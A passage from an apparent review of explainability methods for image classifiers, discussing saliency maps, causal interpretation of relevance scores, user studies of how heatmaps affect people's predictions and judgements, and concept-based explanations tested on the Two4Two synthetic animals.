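Integrated Gradients can be even more misleading. Suppose the back wheel is slightly blurred and its detector gives 0.9. The front detector has the higher value all along the straight line from a baseline of zero, so it gets a relevance of 1 and the back detector gets 0. Yet covering the front wheel lowers the score by only 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.55 for the front detector and 0.45 for the back.

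Whether the front wheel caused the decision depends partly on the definition of a cause. Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Neither wheel passes this test when the score is the larger of the two. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use a broader definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A set of features is an actual cause if changing the whole set would change the outcome, perhaps with some other features held at their actual values, and no smaller set would do. The two wheels together meet this definition, and by Halpern's convention, each part of a cause is also a cause. So two people could disagree about whether the front wheel caused the decision while agreeing about what the classifier would do.

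### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two regions that a saliency map could show. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. Suppose a classifier computes its car score from two detectors, one for each visible wheel. If the score is the larger of the two outputs, one wheel is sufficient, but both must be covered to destroy the classification. If the score is the smaller output, a sufficient region must include both wheels, and covering either one destroys the classification.

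In Dabkowski and Gal's example photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region showed only one seal, including parts of its face with whiskers. They thought even a person would have trouble recognising it, but the classifier was more than 90 percent confident. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to include the evidence for every seal. Someone who mistook the sufficient region for a destroying one would wrongly expect the label to disappear once the whiskers were covered.

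Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often an image has several regions that are each sufficient for a network to classify it confidently. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 percent of a VGG network's confidence. For 80 percent of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. In one photograph of a goldfinch, the network confidently recognized the bird from each of three different regions, although two saliency maps of the photograph showed little sign of this.

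They report an average of about two non-overlapping sufficient regions per photograph, but in their breakdown they list only one such region for 79 percent of the photographs and two or more for 18 percent, which would put the average nearer to 1.2. If the breakdown is right, about one photograph in five has this kind of redundancy, or somewhat more if the search missed regions.

Pixels outside a sufficient region can also affect the classification. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was enough for a ResNet50 network to classify a photograph as "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the network labeled the whole photograph "ladybug". In another photograph, a very small region was enough for the label "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole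 image.

They therefore also looked for regions that are both sufficient and necessary and that reproduce the original confidence. Across three networks, including the vision transformer Swin-T, these regions covered about 53 percent of the image on average, compared with about 4 percent for regions that were only sufficient. Both kinds correctly describe the same classifier, so a viewer needs to know which kind the picture shows before judging how much of the image mattered.

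*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) bases its score on sufficiency, defining a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. If we treat each wheel as one pixel, a wheel has a responsibility of 1 when either wheel is enough and one half when the classifier needs both. Occlusion reverses this ranking, giving a wheel 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A bright wheel on a responsibility map could therefore be one the classifier doesn't need.

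All of these regions depend on what replaces the hidden part of the image. Dabkowski and Gal warn that a green patch may resemble grass and so raise the classifier's probability for "giraffe". Shitole and colleagues found that small regions were sufficient in more photographs when they blurred the rest of the image instead of blacking it out. They suspect that the edges of the black patches disrupted the network.

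### When relevance is a causal effect on the output

A relevance score supports a causal claim about the model if the method obtained it by changing the input and the claim concerns that same change. Occlusion with a grey square measures the causal effect of putting a grey square there. A gradient gives the effect per unit of a very small change in one pixel. Neither measurement requires knowing what causes what in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains this by distinguishing an object's true features from the values that go into the algorithm. The two are normally the same, but an experimenter can change the values without changing the object.

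Their distinction matters for Shapley values because there are two ways to fill in the features that a method leaves out. Suppose half of all photographs show a wolf in snow and the other half show neither. A classifier outputs 1 if it detects snow and 0 otherwise, so its average output is ½. For a photograph of a wolf in snow, the output is 1, and the method has to divide the ½ above the average between the wolf and the snow.

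| How the method fills in a missing feature | Wolf | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| From photographs that match the visible feature | ¼ | ¼ |
| From all photographs, whatever is visible | 0 | ½ |

If the method fills in the snow from photographs with a wolf, the wolf gets credit because a wolf implies snow, even though painting out the wolf would not change this classifier's output. Janzing and colleagues argue that the method should instead draw on all photographs, because this corresponds to changing one input and leaving the others alone. The drawback is that the classifier has to process combinations, such as a wolf without snow, that may never have appeared in its training data.

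Even a correctly calculated effect may not be the one the viewer wants to know about. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose relevance scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, including typical neural networks, someone who uses these scores to predict how the output responds to small changes to the image can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

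An image with a single pixel shows why. The baseline is black (0), the pixel is white (1), and the class score is 0 for black and 1 for white. The relevance has to equal the difference between the scores, so it is 1 however the score changes between black and white. If the score rises steadily, slightly darkening the white pixel lowers it. If the score reaches 1 at mid-grey and stays there, slight darkening changes nothing. If it climbs to 2 at mid-grey and then falls to 1, slight darkening raises it.

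The theorem concerns what people can conclude when any of these models is possible. It doesn't mean that the scores mislead for every network, and they are reliable for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight datasets of tables and images. Four participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) did draw the unsupported conclusion, taking a feature's current contribution as a sign of which way to change the feature.

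Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on many altered inputs, such as X-rays with the watermark changed in several ways.

### What a claim about the world requires

Changing a model's inputs can reveal causes in the world only under further assumptions. One technique, partial dependence, sets a chosen feature to various values and averages the model's output over the data. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) states that this estimates the feature's effect on the real outcome only if the model predicts the outcome well and its other features meet the back-door criterion. Under this criterion, the other features must account for everything that influences both the chosen feature and the outcome, and none of them can be an effect of the chosen feature.

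The watermark fails this test. If one hospital treats the sickest patients and prints a watermark on its X-rays, the hospital explains both the watermark and the higher rate of disease. A model given only the X-rays can't compare patients within the same hospital, so it learns that the watermark predicts disease. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out conditions under which features that change a model's output are direct causes in the world or closely connected with them. It treats unobserved causes, such as the hospital here, as a risk to that conclusion.

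A more basic problem is that a photograph is an effect of the thing it shows, so changing the photograph doesn't change the thing. Erasing the wheels from a picture of a car doesn't remove them from the car. The wall that helped a classifier correct for the light affected the classifier's output but not the dog. A claim that wheels help make something a car, or that an infection causes a shadow on a lung, needs evidence about cars or lungs, and a classifier's relevance scores could at most suggest where to look for it.

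### Predicting the effect of covering a region

Some experiments have tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a classifier would do with an altered image. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 engineering students two versions of a photograph, each with different parts covered, and asked which one the VGG network would more confidently assign to the original class. The students answered ten such questions, first without an explanation and then with one.

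One group saw Grad-CAM maps. Another saw maps from I-GOS, which uses Integrated Gradients to search for the important region. The third saw a structured attention graph, a diagram that starts with up to three regions, each sufficient on its own for the network to classify the image. Below each region, the diagram shows what remains after removing one patch at a time, and the network's confidence each time. For a car, it might show that either the front or the back wheel alone is enough, and how much the confidence drops when that wheel's hubcap is removed.

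| Explanation | Mean correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS map | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM map | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would have given 5. If the groups were equal in size, the results for both kinds of map are within the range expected from guessing. Students with maps were also about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, while students with graphs were more confident when they were right.

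The comparison shows that a heatmap is a poor guide to this kind of question, but it doesn't show that the graph improves people's reasoning about causes, because much of the task consisted of looking up a similar case. The graph contained results from covering parts of the photograph in the question. It did not include the exact versions of the photograph that students had to compare, but when they clicked on one, the program highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it.

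Forty more students used reduced versions of the graph. One version had no click function, and the other showed only the sufficient regions, without the results of removing patches. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full graph. The group without the click function still did significantly better than students with either kind of map, so the highlighting can't explain the whole advantage.

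Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested 42 people with machine-learning experience, after excluding one who had misunderstood the instructions. The classifier, a ResNet18 network, detected whether a photograph contained a bus or train. For each of 12 photographs, participants saw the classifier's answer and a second version in which a random rectangle, 60 percent as wide and as high as the photograph, was blurred. They had to predict whether the blur would change the answer. Beforehand, they studied 32 examples with the classifier's answers for both versions.

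Some participants saw maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the questions. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, the researchers used artificial maps that marked the vehicle if the classifier had detected a bus or train and showed random spots if it hadn't. The artificial maps were meant to show roughly how much any saliency map could help.

| Correct predictions (%) | Maps with examples only | Maps with examples and questions |
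|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1 | 58.3 |
| Artificial map | 54.2 | 68.1 |

People without maps got 56.9 percent right, and none of the six groups differed significantly from them. But the percentages imply that each group had only five to seven people, and the margins of error are 10 to 12 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a real improvement of ten points, so it offers little evidence that maps are useless for this task.

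The participants' descriptions of the classifier may be more informative. If the classifier had found no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring didn't change its answer. This pattern was mentioned by 5 of the 6 people without maps (83 percent), 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps (12.5 percent) and 4 of the 12 with artificial maps (33 percent). Even with such small groups, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the first two.

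Im and colleagues take this as some evidence that explanations can make people miss simple patterns. That would fit the results of Alqaraawi and colleagues, whose participants named fewer general attributes after seeing maps. In both studies, though, people may have noticed something without writing it down. Noticing the pattern did not guarantee good predictions either. Participants could have used it to answer about half of the questions, yet the group that mentioned it most often did only slightly better than chance overall.

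### From the model to the world

Participants in these experiments answered questions about the classifier. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, studied the separate question of whether explanations also change what people believe about causes in the world. Instead of saliency maps or images, they used written counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output.

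In the first experiment, 93 people from the UK and Ireland had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group answered questions about nine factors without hearing of any AI system. Another read that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also received an explanation for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

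For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. Someone who sees a penthouse as a sign of wealth but not a source of it should rate the first question high and the second low.

The explanations made people significantly more willing than both other groups to recommend the factors. They didn't significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, compared with hearing only the prediction. This suggests people were treating the factors more as causes, not just as better predictors. The effect was small, and not significant for education and employment sector, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

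In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants read a warning that correlation does not imply causation. For those who saw explanations, the warning added that these described correlations the system had found, not the actual causes of higher salaries. The warning made people who saw explanations less willing to recommend the factors (p = 0.01), lowering their willingness to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

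The correction was incomplete. Even with the warning, people who saw explanations recommended the factors more than people who had never heard of the AI system (p < 0.001). In this experiment, seeing the prediction alone had already raised recommendations, and the warning did not significantly reduce that effect. Participants also saw the warning again before answering the questions about each factor, so a single notice in a manual might be less effective.

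A recommendation is an imperfect measure of causal belief. Someone might tell Tom to buy an office plant just because it is cheap and harmless. That motive doesn't easily explain the differences between the groups, since a plant costs the same in all of them. But an explanation could make a plant seem worth trying without convincing anyone that plants raise salaries.

In other tasks, it is reasonable to read the explanation as a statement about the world. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people explanations from a simulated app that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Counterfactual explanations helped people predict the app's answers better than plain descriptions did, but no better than causal explanations. The app used a standard formula for blood alcohol, so drinking less would lower both its estimate and the driver's actual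 level. People had no such reason to read the salary system's explanations as statements about the world.

It is uncertain whether saliency maps have a similar effect. A counterfactual explanation is easy to read as causal because it describes a change and its result, while a saliency map only highlights a region of the image. But that region shows part of a real object, and viewers may find it hard to separate the wheel in the photograph from the wheel on the car.

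No image study appears to measure such causal beliefs directly. The studies in Müller's review measured how maps affect people's performance, but a person can predict a classifier perfectly while holding false beliefs about the world. An experiment could show people X-rays with a highlighted watermark and ask separately whether erasing the watermark would change the classifier's answer and whether the watermark has anything to do with how the disease arises. A comparison group that saw the same X-rays and classifier answers without maps would show how much the highlighting changed people's beliefs.

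## Highlighted regions and correct predictions

An attribution method explains the label a classifier chose and does not use the true label. A highlight on a sensible region therefore does not show that the predicted label is right, and knowing whether the label is right does not show whether the classifier used the proper features. People who check a classifier can be tempted to make both inferences, because they often know where the saliency map is bright and whether the label is correct. They may take the highlighted features to be the proper ones when the label is right and a mistake when it is wrong.

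### Right answers for bad reasons

Suppose a classifier labels each photograph as a gila woodpecker or a hairy woodpecker based only on whether the photograph contains a cactus. Someone tests it on 100 photographs of each species.

| Photographs | Number | Classifier's answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gila woodpecker with a cactus | 90 | Gila | Yes |
| Gila woodpecker without a cactus | 10 | Hairy | No |
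| Hairy woodpecker with a cactus | 10 | Gila | No |
| Hairy woodpecker without a cactus | 90 | Hairy | Yes |

The classifier is right 90 percent of the time. An accurate map marks the cactus in all 100 photographs that contain one. A person who judges features by the outcome would approve of the cactus in 90 of these photographs and object to it in 10, although the classifier does the same thing in all 100. Accuracy is 90 percent both with and without a cactus, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the fault. It appears only when the results are separated by species, because the classifier recognises every gila woodpecker pictured with a cactus and none pictured without one.

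A classifier can also use a good feature and still give a wrong answer. Male pine grosbeaks are red, so red plumage is a reasonable clue to the species. If the light makes a goldfinch look red and the classifier labels it "pine grosbeak", an accurate map highlights the plumage. Someone who concluded from this map that the classifier should ignore plumage would discard a useful feature because of one misleading photograph.

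### Eighteen people and a bird classifier

Both examples are based on a classifier that Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues built with deliberate faults for *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022). They fine-tuned a ResNet to recognise ten species of bird. A cactus appeared in every training photograph of a gila woodpecker and in no others. The training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed mainly the red males, so the classifier often mistook the yellow females for goldfinches.

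All 18 participants had experience with machine learning, but six had developed at most one computer vision model. In one-hour sessions, they imagined taking over the classifier from a departing intern and had to decide whether it was ready for use and what to improve. They thought aloud as they worked. The software showed them SmoothGrad maps, written descriptions of the highlighted features, statistics for each species, and a page listing the features an expert would expect.

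About two thirds of the participants succeeded in finding faults. On average, they identified 3.5 faults together with a way to correct them. But when they used the maps to form hypotheses, they typically assumed that the features highlighted in correctly classified photographs were relevant, and then automatically dismissed those highlighted in misclassified photographs as irrelevant. When warned about this assumption, they thought further about what might be wrong.

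"Relevant" here could mean that the classifier used the feature or that the feature belongs to the species. Balayn and colleagues mostly use the second meaning. The inference fails under both meanings because, whether the prediction was right or wrong, the classifier used the cactus and the cactus was not part of the woodpecker.

The evidence that people make this inference is thin. Balayn and colleagues don't say how many participants made it, and quote none of them on it. The software may also have encouraged the inference. When participants selected a pair of species, the software sorted the photographs and maps into columns by true and predicted species, which can lead people to look for a difference between right and wrong answers. Müller lists the finding as a general tendency, but cites only this study for it. A controlled test would show all participants the same photographs and maps,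 tell half the participants that the labels were right and the other half that they were wrong, and ask both groups which features the classifier had used.

### Faults that accuracy hides

Participants concentrated on the species with many errors. Until the researchers prompted them, they often forgot that a classifier can recognise a species accurately from the wrong features. Some found such a fault by accident while investigating an error, when they noticed that the maps of correctly classified photographs also highlighted something odd. Others noticed words such as "water" or "branch" in the list of features for a species.

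Statistics can make the problem worse if people use them to rank features by how often they lead to correct predictions. Balayn and colleagues give an example with invented figures, where the classifier is right 90 percent of the time when it uses the cactus but only 20 percent of the time when it uses the breast and belly. A developer who trusted this ranking would let the classifier keep using the cactus.

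One participant stopped searching for faults too early. After seeing a few photographs, this person decided that the classifier depended too much on colour for most species, then looked at other species for confirmation without working out which colours caused trouble. The original study reports this for one person, though Müller describes it as something that happens to AI experts in general. A related mistake was more common. Some participants formed a hypothesis from very few images, did not check it, and proposed a correction for a fault that wasn't there.

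Few participants asked whether the explanations were accurate. Two wanted to know how the software computed the saliency maps, and none considered that some of the highlighted pixels might be noise. Four questioned the verbal summaries, including whether a description of the highlighted pixels captured what the classifier had responded to.

### Sensible highlights on wrong answers

The opposite inference, that a sensible highlight means a right answer, would be useful if maps looked less sensible when the model was wrong. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. The model they used combined a convolutional network with a transformer to answer questions about photographs, a task related to classification. When asked what kind of truck was in a photograph of a dump truck, the model answered "pickup",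 even though the map correctly marked the truck.

These maps showed the transformer's attention weights. The researchers measured how sensible each map was by comparing it with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. How well a map matched where people looked was therefore almost useless for judging whether the model's answer was right.

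People seemed to rely on the match anyway. When Ray and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether the model would answer correctly, the workers were more optimistic about sets of questions whose maps matched human attention better. The maps may not have caused this optimism, because a question about one large object in the middle of a photograph may produce a sensible map and also seem easy to someone who sees no map.

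Across all questions, the maps appeared to have little net effect. These results also include two groups that saw an additional error map, which marks regions the model might process wrongly.

| What people saw | Correct when the model was right (%) | Correct when the model was wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.0 | 49.3 | 57.2 |
| Attention map | 63.2 | 49.6 | 56.9 |
| Attention map chosen for usefulness, with error map | 59.5 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
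| Attention map trained to resemble human attention, with error map | 65.2 | 55.1 | 60.1 |

People without maps expected the model to be right on 64.0 percent of the questions it got right and 50.7 percent of those it got wrong. With attention maps, the figures were 63.2 and 50.4 percent. These rates are nearly the same, so any optimism caused by sensible maps must have been offset by pessimism from odd ones.

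Training the maps to resemble human attention made them more convincing but not much more informative. Their correlation with human attention rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone who judges a saliency map by how well it matches the regions people would choose.

The error maps came from a second network trained to predict when the first would fail. People who saw them were about three percentage points more accurate than people without maps, although the paper's summary reports a 30 percent improvement. The gain doesn't mean that they understood the first network better. Ray and colleagues point out that a map could mark the centre of the photograph when the second network expects success and random places when it expects failure. Such a map would score very well on their automatic measure of helpfulness, because people who trust sensible highlights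 would make the right prediction. It would warn people of likely errors without showing how the first network reached its answer.

### Agreeing with the label

Many studies measure whether people accept the model's label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 laypeople photographs, each with a ResNet-34 network's label and confidence score. Half saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and half saw dogs of 120 breeds. Before each photograph, participants saw a definition of the predicted class and three examples of it. They then judged whether the label was right.

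One group saw nothing more. A second group saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that gives the class the highest score. A fourth group saw a map of the most conspicuous object, computed without the classifier. Instead of a map, the last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph being classified. The researchers chose equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs for the comparison below, which shows how often people accepted the label.

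| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, right label (%) | ImageNet, wrong label (%) | Dogs, right label (%) | Dogs, wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6 | 39.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 83.8 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| Three similar training photographs | 89.3 | 36.7 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

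On dog images, Extremal Perturbation maps raised acceptance of correct labels by 4 percentage points and of wrong labels by 9. Nguyen and colleagues note that the maps often highlighted a broad region of the dog's body rather than a feature that distinguishes the breed. Most people don't know which feature that would be, and a highlighted body is compatible with any breed, so the map gives them no reason to reject a label.

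Greater agreement isn't always harmful. Let $q$ be the share of labels that are right, $a$ the increase in acceptance of right labels, and $b$ the increase in acceptance of wrong ones. The share of correct decisions then changes by

$$\Delta = q\,a - (1 - q)\,b$$

For Extremal Perturbation and dogs, $a$ is 3.9 points and $b$ is 9.2, so the map helps if more than about 70 percent of the labels are right and hurts otherwise. This assumes the mix of easy and hard photographs stays the same. In the full experiment, two thirds of the labels were wrong, because the researchers added photographs they had altered almost invisibly to fool the classifier. People who saw these maps judged 56.7 percent of the dog labels correctly, significantly fewer than the 61.7 percent judged correctly by people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

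For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. By this estimate, people with heatmaps were correct up to 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence level would have been correct 80.8 percent of the time.

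Higher acceptance of wrong labels does not show that people misread the relevance of a feature. Similar training photographs, which had no highlights to misread, raised acceptance of wrong dog labels almost as much as Extremal Perturbation did. Any extra material that appears to support the label may have this effect. A person could also understand that the classifier used the dog's head and still accept a wrong breed because they can't tell the two breeds apart.

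One analysis by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people take a sensible highlight as a sign that the label is correct. For correctly labelled photographs, they compared how well each map located the object with the share of people who accepted the label. If people accepted labels because the map was in the right place, acceptance should rise with the map's accuracy in locating the object. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so any such effect was weak. But only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the acceptance rates are very imprecise and could hide a stronger relationship.

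### Highlights on healthy retinas

Medical experts know which features matter, so they should be better able to question a highlight. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs from patients with diabetes. The doctors graded them for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina's blood vessels, without help, with a neural network's grades, or with the grades and an Integrated Gradients map.

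Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, reports that the doctors' accuracy for moderate or worse disease was 79 percent without help, 88 percent with the model's grades, and 89 percent with grades and maps. It lists specificity separately, so "accuracy" probably means sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that the doctors identified. Nearly all of the improvement came from the grades. Help from the model also made the doctors more confident.

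The small overall difference between grades and maps hides two opposite effects. Müller reports that maps made the doctors more accurate when the disease was present but less accurate when it was absent. In a diseased eye, a map can direct a doctor to a small haemorrhage that is easy to miss. But a map of a healthy eye may also have bright areas, which a doctor may mistake for damage.

Müller discusses these false diagnoses together with cases in which people repeat a model's errors. A doctor may have repeated the network's error if the network also graded the healthy eye as diseased. But if the network graded the eye as healthy, a doctor who diagnosed disease because of the highlight disagreed with the network and misread the map, taking a region that influenced the grade as a sign of disease. The overall results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. That would require the network's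 grade for each healthy eye that a doctor misdiagnosed, and ideally the doctor's account of what the highlight meant.

Later medical studies in the review were no more encouraging. Jin and colleagues (2024) found that maps did not help doctors grade brain tumours. Jungmann and colleagues (2023) found that maps alone did not make breast cancer diagnosis more accurate, but maps together with the model's predictions and confidence did.

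### Results across 68 studies

Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications that appeared between 2016 and early 2024. Most used convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG. The table includes the 47 studies that compared showing people maps with showing them no explanation.

| Effect of maps on performance | Studies | Share of the 47 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3 |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8 |
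| No effect | 33 | 70.2 |

A study counts in every category for which it had at least one result, so the categories overlap. The retina study counts in all three. The numbers in the table add up to 73, so at least 13 studies appear more than once. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, since a study with a large overall benefit and a small harm in one condition counts equally as a benefit and a harm.

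The quality of the evidence also varied. The review had no minimum standard for sample size or analysis, and only 36 of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance. A finding of "no effect" may therefore mean that a study was too small to detect one. The review also lists HIVE as showing benefits, even though HIVE's baseline was weak.

The results are clearer when grouped by what people had to judge. When people judged the model, such as by predicting its answer or finding its faults, maps tended to help if the model was wrong. When they judged the image, such as by deciding whether an eye was diseased, maps helped only if the model was right.

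People who judge a model often start by expecting it to be right, especially on images they find easy themselves. Suppose they expect a right answer 80 percent of the time, whatever the image. Without maps, they will correctly predict 80 percent of the model's right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Now suppose the map looks odd for half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, and people always expect an error when they see an odd map. Correct predictions will then rise to 60 percent for wrong answers and fall to 72 percent for right ones. This gain on wrong answers disappears if the maps look equally sensible in both cases, as those of Ray and colleagues nearly did.

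When people make judgements about an image, the map mainly directs their attention. If the model is right, the highlighted region often contains the evidence they need, such as a damaged blood vessel, but if the model is wrong, the map may draw attention to whatever suggested the wrong label. The clearest benefits came from studies that used maps to teach people to distinguish similar categories, such as species of butterfly or bird. The maps showed learners where to look, and the learners later did better on a test.

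A map could produce the same pattern just by making people accept more of the model's labels, even if they learn nothing from the highlighted region. They would then make more correct decisions when the model is right and fewer when it is wrong. This happened with Extremal Perturbation and the dogs. The teaching studies are better evidence that people can use the highlighted location, because they measured what learners could do afterwards.

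The two types of task are also hard to separate, because deciding whether a label is right involves both the image and the model. Müller classified the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues as being about the image, but a 2023 study by Maehigashi and colleagues as being about the model. In the 2023 study, people accepted or rejected a model's suggestions, and well-placed, easily understood maps led them to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

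The pattern has exceptions. Maps did not help people predict the classifier's errors in Colin and colleagues' fox task. In Balayn and colleagues' study, maps of correct predictions helped people discover that an accurate classifier could still depend on the wrong features. Someone who examined only the woodpecker classifier's errors would see 10 photographs with a cactus and miss the other 90.

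## Finding relevant features from concept explanations

Concept explanations might separate an animal's colour from its shape, which a saliency map can't do. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether concepts help people identify relevant features, using computer-generated animals and a classifier whose use of each feature they had measured. People who studied concepts identified the relevant features far less often than people who only saw images sorted by the classifier's output.

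### Finding concepts automatically

With TCAV, an analyst has to think of a concept, such as stripes, before testing for it. Automatic methods instead search a classifier's activations for recurring patterns. ACE (2019) cuts photographs into segments and groups those that activate the network similarly. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the grouping with a factorisation.

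They run photographs of one class through a convolutional network and stop at a late layer. Every place in a photograph then has a list of activations, one from each feature map. Together the lists form a large table $V$, which the method approximates as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$V \approx S P, \qquad S \ge 0, \quad P \ge 0$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept, represented as a typical pattern of activations. Each row of $S$ records how much of each concept is present at one place. Suppose a layer has three feature maps and the method finds the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A place with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two units of the first concept and one unit of the second.

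Zhang and colleagues display a concept by choosing five photographs with high scores for it and highlighting the areas where the score is in the upper half of its range. A viewer who sees five dogs with highlighted ears might call the concept "ears".

Finding a concept's relevance to the class score requires a further calculation. In ResNet50, the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, averaged over all positions. If the weights for "husky" are 1, 1 and −1, each unit of the first concept adds 3 to the sum and each unit of the second subtracts 2. Both concepts are present in the photograph, but a row of highlighted photographs for each would not show that one raises the score and the other lowers it. For earlier layers, the method can only estimate an average slope, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last layer.

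### Two animals made of blocks

To test whether people find the right features, researchers need images in which they can vary each feature separately. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents a program that draws two abstract animals, called Peeky and Stretchy, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The program also controls the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture and the background colour. Nobody has prior beliefs about how a classifier should recognise these animals, whereas some participants in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues reasoned about riding equipment when judging photographs of horses.

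For their own study, Sixt and colleagues made the legs ambiguous in a small share of the images. In those images, colour provided extra information because Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red. Block shape was redundant because it helped distinguish the animals only when the legs were clear, in which case Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones. Background and posture were not associated with either animal.

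They trained an invertible neural network, which can also run backwards from features to an image. The network computes a single class score, and the sign of the score determines which of the two animals it predicts. It classified 96.7 percent of test images correctly. To establish which factors were relevant to the network, they changed one factor at a time and compared the outputs.

| Factor changed | Predictions that flipped (%) | Median change in class score | R² |
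|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7 | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1 | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9 | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The flip rate alone hardly distinguishes block shape from bending. The last column adds the direction of the change. Sixt and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the score from the change in the factor, and R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. Suppose a bluer background raises the score by 0.5 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest. The score changes in every image, but R² is 0 because the bluer background doesn't help predict whether the score rises or falls. Making the animal bluer did move the score in a fairly consistent direction.

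On this basis, they counted legs, colour and shape as relevant and background and posture as irrelevant. This is a sensible way to find what the network had learned about the two animals. But an attribute counted as irrelevant can still have a causal effect on the output, since a new background flipped one prediction in 38. A straight-line fit can also miss a systematic effect. If the network responded to the contrast between animal and background, a bluer background would raise the score for some animals and lower it for others, and R² could still be near 0.

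### The sorted grid, altered images and concepts

Sixt and colleagues asked people whether each attribute was relevant to the system. They had considered asking instead whether the classifier was fit for use, but in pilot studies people approved classifiers they knew to be biased.

The simplest display was a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. The 2021 *Two4Two* paper tested a larger grid on 30 people, using a classifier biased by colour and rotation. Of these, 83 percent recognised that the legs mattered, but only 43 percent found the colour bias and 47 percent the rotation bias. In a preliminary study in 2022, 43 people saw the smaller grid and 49 percent recognised that colour was relevant, which left room for a better explanation to improve on the grid.

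The main study compared the grid with counterfactual images and concepts. To make a counterfactual image, the researchers took the network's features $z$ for an animal and moved them in the direction of the classifier's weights $w$. The score is $w \cdot z + b$, so a step of size $\alpha$ changes it by a known amount:

$$w \cdot (z + \alpha w) + b - (w \cdot z + b) = \alpha \, w \cdot w$$

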